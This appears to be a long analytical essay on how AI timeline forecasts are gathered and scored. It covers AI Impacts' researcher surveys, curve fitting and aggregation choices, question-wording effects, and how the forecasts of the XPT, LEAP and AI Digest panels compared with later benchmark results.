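AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. In 2016 and 2022 it contacted researchers from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and about 21% and 17% responded. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it found email addresses for 20,066 authors, 92% of the total, and 18,459 worked. It offered payment to a random group of 1,003 people and nothing to another 1,003, compared the response rates, and decided to pay everyone $50. 2,778 people, or 15%, answered at least one question.

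AI Impacts told respondents to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that the questionnaire would take about 15 minutes, and asked for their "current best guesses". To cover more subjects in that time, it gives each person a random selection of questions. In 2023 each respondent saw four of 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 answers. The tasks ranged from folding laundry to solving a famous open problem in mathematics. AI Impacts counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose to, build a system for it in less than a year.

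In other questions, one group of respondents estimated when there would be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group estimated when there would be full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concern when the technology will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

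The software then randomly assigns each respondent one of two question formats. Half the respondents give the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed probabilities). The other half give the chance within set periods, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed years). Either way, each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability.

### Turning three answers into a curve

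Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey and lists the median answers to the HLMI question. With fixed probabilities, they were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Suppose one respondent gave exactly these three answers. AI Impacts fills in the other years with a gamma distribution, whose curve starts at zero and rises towards 100%:

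F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)] × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

Here F(t) is the chance that HLMI arrives within t years, k controls the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The fitted k and θ are the values that minimize the sum of squared differences between the curve and the three answers. For this respondent, a k of about 1.6 and a θ of about 15.5 years fit well.

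| Years ahead | Respondent's answer | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 9.4% |
| 10 | None | 23.7% |
| 20 | 50% | 50.3% |
| 50 | 90% | 89.5% |

The 24% figure for ten years comes from the choice of curve, since the respondent gave no estimate for ten years. Any figure between 10% and 50% would be consistent with the three answers.

The curve fits many people's answers less well. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable, but some of the worst curves matched two answers and missed the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a later date from one in ten to one in 5,000.

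The squared difference causes this problem, because it treats a gap of ten percentage points near 100% the same as a gap of ten points near 50%. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead. For stated probabilities pᵢ and fitted probabilities fᵢ, it is:

−Σ [pᵢ ln fᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − fᵢ)]

By this measure, moving from 90% to 99.98% is about 26 times as bad as an equally large move up from 50%. Adamczewski's own analysis avoids this problem with flexible curves that pass through all three points. This hardly changed the group's overall forecast, so the fitting is a much smaller concern than the next step.

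### Combining the curves

AI Impacts takes each year in turn and averages all the respondents' probabilities for that year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Taking the median probability for each year would be just as simple, but it can give a very different picture. Three invented respondents show why:

| | By 2035 | By 2060 | By 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 60% | 90% | 100% |
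| Respondent B | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Respondent C | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| **Mean** | 23% | 48% | 70% |
| **Median** | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The mean and the median give nearly the same chance for 2060. But for a funder planning for 2035, the mean gives a chance of about one in four and the median about one in ten. Adamczewski found the same pattern for every milestone he plotted, with the median giving lower chances at first and higher chances later. The mean's curve rises more slowly because the mean gives some weight to minority views at both ends.

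Averaging the years directly would not work because a few enormous answers raised the mean time until a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to about 457,000 years.

Statisticians sometimes recommend averaging odds geometrically, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric method gives 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use this method directly, because many of the fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100% and a single such curve determines the result. When he limited the extremes by treating every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%, the result was roughly the ordinary mean. AI Impacts' method therefore barely distinguishes someone who thinks HLMI unlikely from someone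 who thinks it almost impossible.

Adamczewski also combined the HLMI and full-automation questions into one forecast. The table compares that forecast with his reconstruction of AI Impacts' approach.

| Questions used | How the curves are combined | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI) | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
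| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same questionnaires can therefore yield a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2110. Adamczewski had only moderate confidence that combining the questions was an improvement, and very low confidence that the median was better than the mean, so the 2073 figure is not a correction of the 2047 one. He was much surer that the results should show the range of opinion, which the 50% year alone leaves out. In his combined analysis, the middle half of respondents' estimates of the chance of full automation by 2048 ran from 1% to 60%.

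Respondents may not realise how much they disagree. AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their views on the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, and only 10% said "a lot". Yet among respondents who estimated when HLMI would become 50% likely, the answers ranged from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 years at the 85th.

### The main results

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the first three surveys.

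| Survey | Responses | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but it moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were little more than a year apart. ChatGPT came out between those last two surveys. AI Impacts also invited authors from more venues in 2023, but their opinions were similar to those of NeurIPS and ICML authors, so the new venues probably don't explain the change.

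Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% year moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 of them it moved later. If researchers had reached the new HLMI date by reconsidering what machines would soon be able to do, their task forecasts would probably have changed more. The HLMI date may partly reflect a general mood about AI, which changed a lot in 2023.

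The survey was also better suited than interviews to measuring how common an opinion is. In 2023, 299 people judged the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of these, 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and 47% thought this was unlikely or quite unlikely. If the respondents represent the field, the 29% has a margin of error of about five points, compared with more than 20 points for the counts from Field and colleagues' interviews. Unlike the interviews, however, the survey doesn't give the reasons for people's answers.

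AI Impacts also asked about research priorities, and the answers depended on how specific the question was. About 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. When they were asked about one safety problem (highly capable systems pursuing goals that conflict with human values), 31% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI and 30% thought it less valuable. A funder could cite the first result as strong support for safety research, but the second gives little guidance on which safety research to fund.

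### Tasks, occupations and the wording of questions

Answers to the two questions about general human ability differ by 69 years in the 2023 survey, and by more than 60 in every survey compared. This gap is hard to justify logically. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) could presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI. The software assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of respondents can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

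*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, considers several explanations. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make automation seem further away than reading the phrase "every task" does. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

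Asked which jobs would be automated last, respondents most often named computer and mathematical work (91 answers), ahead of science (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). That choice looks poor in hindsight, because three years later AI was writing most of Anthropic's code and proving major theorems. Respondents may have overestimated the difficulty of the work they knew best.

The form of the date question also had a large effect. People who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years ahead, while people who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years ahead. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can give low percentages for fixed years, but with fixed probabilities they still have to name a year for 90%. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight them equally.

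For a ten-year horizon, the fixed-years answers are the most direct evidence, since they involve no fitted curve.

| Chance within ten years (2023) | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% | 18% |
| Full automation of labour | 0% | 6% |

In the worked example, the median answers to the fixed-probability questions implied a 24% chance within ten years. Depending on the wording and the summary, the same population's estimated chance that machines could do all human work by 2033 ranged from zero to about one in four. Surveying more people would not narrow this range, because the wording causes it.

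Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question suggested, so the date in any single forecast deserves little trust. Changes between surveys are more informative because AI Impacts uses almost the same wording each time. In 2023, the forecast dates for both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation moved earlier. Adamczewski found that reports about the survey mentioned the HLMI date far more often than the full-automation date, so most of the public has seen only the earlier of the two.

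AI Impacts also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had progressed since they joined it. At a constant pace, an area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would take another 20. The median projection was 19 years, close to the direct HLMI answer of 24 and far from the 93 for full automation. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because the respondents had typically worked in their area for just five years and most thought progress had sped up.

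### The 2016 forecasts ten years later

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reported the results of the 2016 survey, which covered 32 tasks and several occupations. Respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do about two-thirds of the tasks by 2026. The table lists some of the clearer cases.

| Milestone | 50% year in the 2016 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019, when the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker |
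| Beat the best StarCraft II players using only video of the screen | 2022 | Partly in 2019. AlphaStar reached grandmaster level, but it didn't work from video |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Missed. Robots could fold clothes a few years later, but slowly |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About 2023 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | About 2022 |
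| Write simple Python programs from a specification and examples | 2024 | 2021 or 2022 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions using ordinary robot hardware | 2024 | Missed |
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020, on the standard set of 57 games |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | 2022 or 2023 |
| Drive trucks better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | Open. Driverless trucks began commercial trips in Texas in 2025 |
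| Work as a retail salesperson | 2031 | Open |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2049 | Open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Open |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2059 | 2026, though the question also required AI to choose the theorems |

Of the nine milestones with dates up to 2026, six arrived one to five years early, two missed their dates, and the result for StarCraft depends on how strictly one reads the question. About half of a well-calibrated group's milestones should arrive by their 50% years, so six or seven out of nine is a respectable result. The errors were small compared with those in the 1964 RAND study, where machine intelligence and good translation came decades late.

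AI mastered language, programming and games sooner than the surveyed researchers expected, but robots took longer than expected to handle ordinary objects.

The researchers did much worse on advanced mathematics, where AI reached two milestones 25 and 33 years before the 50% dates. A 50% year of 2059 does not rule out success in 2026. If a forecaster thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive in each year that it remains unreached, a 50% year 43 years ahead implies a chance of about 15% within ten years. One such surprise would be unremarkable, and the two early arrivals are closer to one surprise than two because the milestones depend on many of the same advances.

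Later surveys did not steadily correct these dates. Grace and colleagues compare 2016 with the later surveys for 18 tasks, and the predicted dates had moved later for 15 and earlier for three. AI Impacts kept old tasks on the list even when AI had arguably completed them, so in October 2023 researchers were still estimating when AI would write a good high-school essay. Keeping these tasks makes the series consistent, but the answers show that many respondents either hadn't noticed an achievement or didn't accept that it met the description. It would help to ask respondents first whether AI can already do the task.

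### Mathematics in the 2024 survey

In October 2023, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, by about 2050. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and received 1,580 responses. By then, AI models trained to reason at length had appeared, and mathematics was one of their strengths. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median estimate for this milestone was nevertheless about 2054.

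Todd reports that in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the motion of fluids. Formally validating the result could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Few people had predicted this. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

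Under the assumption used above, a 50% year about 30 years ahead implies only a 4% chance within 21 months. If the solution holds up, this miss is worse than the 2016 ones, although the respondents had eight more years of evidence. The survey's definition of feasibility makes the miss worse still, because if a laboratory solved the problem in September 2026, it had probably been able to build such a system "in less than a year" for some time before that, perhaps since late 2025.

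Todd, who also underestimated the pace of progress, suggests two reasons that may apply to the respondents. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas. Both views were reasonable at the time. Each respondent saw only a few tasks in a 15-minute questionnaire, and most probably had no special knowledge of AI for mathematics, so they had little reason to doubt the common belief that the solution to a famous problem must be decades away.

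The title of AI Impacts' 2024 report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, goes on to describe the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The forecast date for mathematics is apparently four years later than in 2023, though the two figures may come from different ways of combining answers. In October 2025, AI Impacts was still describing the results as "coming soon". A survey that takes more than ten months to publish can mislead readers even if it recorded opinion accurately, because many respondents may have changed their minds by then.

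HLMI does not necessarily also come decades before the date the survey gives. It requires machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than people, so its date depends on the last task machines master, which is more likely to be something like laundry or LEGO than mathematics. The 2023 answers fit this definition poorly, since they put HLMI in 2047 and the solution of a famous mathematical problem three years later. Both dates make sense only if respondents think machines could surpass human mathematicians without being likely to solve such a problem soon afterwards.

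### Who answers, and whether they are experts on timing

Critics of the series often point out that only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 responded. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this rate is normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but its estimate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A later survey of AI researchers had 53% more respondents than the 2023 survey, but a response rate of 4%.

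Even with a normal response rate, the people who answered may differ from those who didn't, so Grace's other replies are more useful here. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", which gave people with strong views on AI risk less reason to take part. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The most-skipped question, which 10% left blank, was about when AI would be able to do the job of an AI researcher.

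AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't responded. Women were about 66% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, and researchers with more than 1,000 citations were about 69% as likely. Where people studied matters more for the dates. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents. A fully representative sample would therefore probably give a somewhat earlier date. However, most of Grace's evidence concerns the survey's questions about human extinction, and it rules out serious bias in those answers better than in the dates.

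Surveys of AI researchers could be biased even if everyone invited responded. Sarma and colleagues note that they may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential, since optimism is one reason to enter it. Paying respondents can't correct this. In mathematics and language, though, the researchers expected too little progress, so optimism was not their main error.

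Publishing at a conference may not make someone an expert on the timing of AI progress. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical influences on progress. Grace still defends asking them because every policy on AI already relies on somebody's guess about the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of one official. She recommends treating the dates as rough estimates that may justify more careful analysis, and does not want governments to act on the exact numbers.

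That defence is strong when the alternative is an official's unstated guess, but weaker when a government can consult forecasters with a record of accuracy or commission people to spend weeks on a single question. AI Impacts could learn which respondents deserve more weight by adding a few questions with deadlines one or two years away and inviting the same people back. Each of its surveys so far has drawn a new sample and published anonymous answers, so nobody can tell whether the researchers who forecast essays correctly in 2016 were also right about mathematics.

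## Expert panels scored against outcomes

Some panel organisers record each person's forecasts, set resolution criteria in advance, and score the forecasts when the dates arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has run two such panels that cover AI. Both compare subject experts with superforecasters, who are generalists who ranked among the most accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics.

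### The 2022 tournament

An ordinary tournament rewards accuracy alone, which gives people little reason to work hard on a question about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, pointed out that feedback on such questions comes slowly and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) began a few months later. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, first alone and then in teams. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

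By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
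| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these figures are the chances of a result at least as good as the real one, a well-calibrated group's figures should be spread evenly between 0 and 100% over many questions and average about 50%. On four independent questions, such a group would average 9.7% or lower about once in a thousand times, and 24.6% or lower about once in 25. The four questions were not independent, because the same few language models produced all the results, so the superforecasters had one very large surprise rather than four separate ones.

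Jacob Steinhardt had already run forecasting contests on AI benchmarks, including MATH, between 2021 and 2023, and both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. Sarma and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

### Equal accuracy overall

Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own domain were no more accurate than superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

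The climate questions help explain how experts could do so much better than superforecasters on AI but only equal them overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more from the technology than superforecasters did in both fields, so they made smaller errors on AI but larger ones on climate technology.

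Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have worked very badly for MATH scores. But forecasters who have learned from years of geopolitical questions that dramatic change is rare may expect the same of AI, which could be one reason superforecasters were so far off. The group's median beat a typical individual by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

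The organisers had hoped to learn whose views of the distant future deserve more trust. They compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with that person's estimates of various long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. A government therefore can't get an agreed view of 2100 by selecting the best short-range forecasters of 2022. This may change as more questions resolve. The next group is due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

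### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's second panel focuses on AI and surveys the same people roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel, known as LEAP, began in June 2025 with 339 experts, including much-cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff of AI companies and policy specialists. LEAP also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, or waves, about three times as long as AI Impacts expects its respondents to take. Their written reasons for their answers averaged 92 words.

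For most quantities, panellists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, so the organisers can measure both how unsure each person is and how much people disagree. When forecasts are combined with equal weights, the total variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. If one expert expects a benchmark score of 60% and another expects 80%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average individual variance is 100 and the variance between their means is also 100. The total is 200, a standard deviation of about 14 points. Across LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement, so a survey that collected only each expert's best guess would have missed about half of the variation.

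Computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts in LEAP's first three waves. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, by contrast, company researchers and academics disagreed, though LEAP's industry group includes many people who don't work at frontier laboratories.

### Forecasts that already have outcomes

Most of LEAP's headline forecasts are for 2030 or 2040. Several benchmarks reached the forecast levels much sooner.

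| Median expert forecast | When made | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% on hard LiveCodeBench Pro programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030 | Late 2025 | 33% almost as soon as the survey closed |
| 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by 2030 | 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
| A METR task time horizon of 3.4 hours, at 80% success, by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours before the survey closed |
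| 60% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 2025 | AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take years |
| Generative AI assists 18% of US work hours in 2030 | 2025 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |

The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The forecast clearly missed under the resolution criteria, but the result is limited evidence about ability because, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, and the best earlier models had solved one each, though not all the same one. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. With so few problems, a score of five is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from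 about 15% to 58%. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

The result is clearer for FrontierMath, where only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and AI passed that level more than four years early. The public's median forecast was 50%.

The experts' forecast of a 60% chance of success on a Millennium problem by 2040 is compatible with success in 2026. But if they thought a first solution was equally likely each year, they gave the first year only about a 6% chance. Their forecast was still much closer to the outcome than the researchers' in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, although the experts' question was easier to satisfy because it also counted substantial help from AI.

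The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave two time-horizon forecasts that are hard to reconcile. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and the panel expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert forecast 2030. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown after 2026, or they may have treated the date question and the quantity question separately, much as AI Impacts' respondents did with tasks and occupations.

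The work-hours forecast shows how organisers can cause errors by giving panellists an inaccurate baseline. They told panellists that AI assisted 2% of work hours in 2024, but a later version of the research they were using implied about 4.1%. Todd reports that most panellists expected about 4% by the end of 2025, double the figure they had seen. The actual figure was 5.7%, about 40% above the corrected baseline. The panellists' forecasts were too low because of the starting figure, even though they had, if anything, overestimated growth.

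How a forecast is scored can also depend on the question's wording. In May and June 2026 the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that on 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models, so the question is still open even though a government has intervened in access to AI.

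Written reasons can keep a forecast from being misread. In a wave published in February 2026, superforecasters expected AI to beat their own record on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, by 2028. Experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. In its summary, the institute called the superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many of them had explained that an early win would mean little, because the human baseline dated from a single exercise in 2024, many questions rewarded access to data, and developers could enter many systems until one got lucky. Good Judgment supplies superforecasters' analysis to clients, so it has an interest here, but the institute's full report contained the same reservations. According to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the institute announced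 in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled humans on the test. Matching them falls short of the win the superforecasters predicted, but their 2028 date no longer looks bullish.

### What "general AI by 2050" means

In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

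But these dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which panellists gave a median probability of 80%. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough unconditional forecast.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the experts' overall probability of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, not 2050. For a funder with a ten-year plan, the useful figure is the typical expert's probability of AGI by 2036, which was under 20%.

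The panellists had not forecast AGI in these terms before, so there are no earlier dates to compare with theirs. But they did rate twice, in summer 2025 and nine months later, how important AI would be by 2040. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

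The same people answered both surveys, so a change of sample cannot have caused these shifts, as it could have in the AI Impacts surveys. The shifts are small: three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% gave answers more than one point higher and 11% more than one point lower. Between the two surveys, AI reached the programming score that the median expert had forecast for 2030, about five years early, but this apparently did little to change most participants' expectations for 2040. Some may have reasoned, sensibly, that a test score is weak evidence about society, and others may have just stuck to their earlier view.

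### Questions that the panel will settle by vote

For the eighth wave's AGI question, AGI will count as having arrived once more than half of LEAP panellists agree that it has. This approach had already led to a misreported result in the first wave. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030, then estimated what percentage of panellists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest match to the world. The average estimate was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues originally reported as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

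Yarrow Bouchard noticed the discrepancy, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, set out the three questions that readers could confuse: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose it. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance but thinks the panel is fallible and slightly prone to see progress as rapid might answer 36% to the second question.

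The third question is further still from the first. Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel the expert thinks would then vote "rapid", and b the share that would do so otherwise. The expected share is:

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

A published s of 23% therefore fits very different beliefs about AI.

| Share voting "rapid" if progress is rapid (a) | Share voting "rapid" if it isn't (b) | Implied chance of rapid progress (p) |
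|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Even this assumes that people reported the expected share, which is the best answer when organisers score by squared error, as LEAP does. Few respondents can have worked that out during a survey with a scenario question three and a half pages long. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question. titotal concludes that nobody can be sure which question the respondents thought they were answering.

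The institute corrected the wording throughout its paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the design on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct question could never be scored. Ezra Karger of the institute added that an expert who will insist on "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully predict colleagues' answers. He also thought the error had no large effect on the paper's five main findings. titotal had described the error's effect on the results as large, but called this reply a fair point and agreed that a flaw in one of 18 questions did not invalidate the rest.

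The defence works better for measuring forecasting skill than for finding out what experts believe, and experts may not know one another's views well. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), AI research and policy experts guessed their own group's median probability that digital minds would exist by 2040. Their average guess was 32%, but the actual median was 50%. titotal proposes asking people directly for their own probability and adding a separate question about the vote. This takes a minute or two more per person and would have avoided the dispute.

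Bouchard also raised an objection that the correction doesn't address. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by 2030. Anyone who expected less progress still had to choose "slow", and reading that scenario as the baseline may have pulled other answers upward.

Later waves make heavy use of the same scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in June and July 2026 the median expert forecast 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 1.65 million if it is slow. At most one of these forecasts can be scored, and only after someone decides which scenario came true. The difference between them, which a health ministry would want to know, cannot be checked.

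### A contest over a single year

Forecasters in another exercise predicted benchmark results much more accurately. Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far more confident of fast progress than AI Impacts' respondents.

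| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
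| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was very accurate, partly because of when the survey ran. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the top score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was well below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and somewhat above it among those who answered afterwards. The combined median fell between the two.

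On Cybench, some forecasters had not looked at the trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected the usual rapid climb to about 90%, but scores stopped short of that. Epoch AI could not find a convincing explanation for this and suspected it was due to chance.

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world were less accurate. Revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year. The survey's starting figure was out of date. About $6.4 billion would have been right, but even tripling that gives only $19 billion. Forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. They gave 60% and 65% to increases in its cybersecurity and autonomy ratings, and both happened. The three forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse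 than answering 50% each time.

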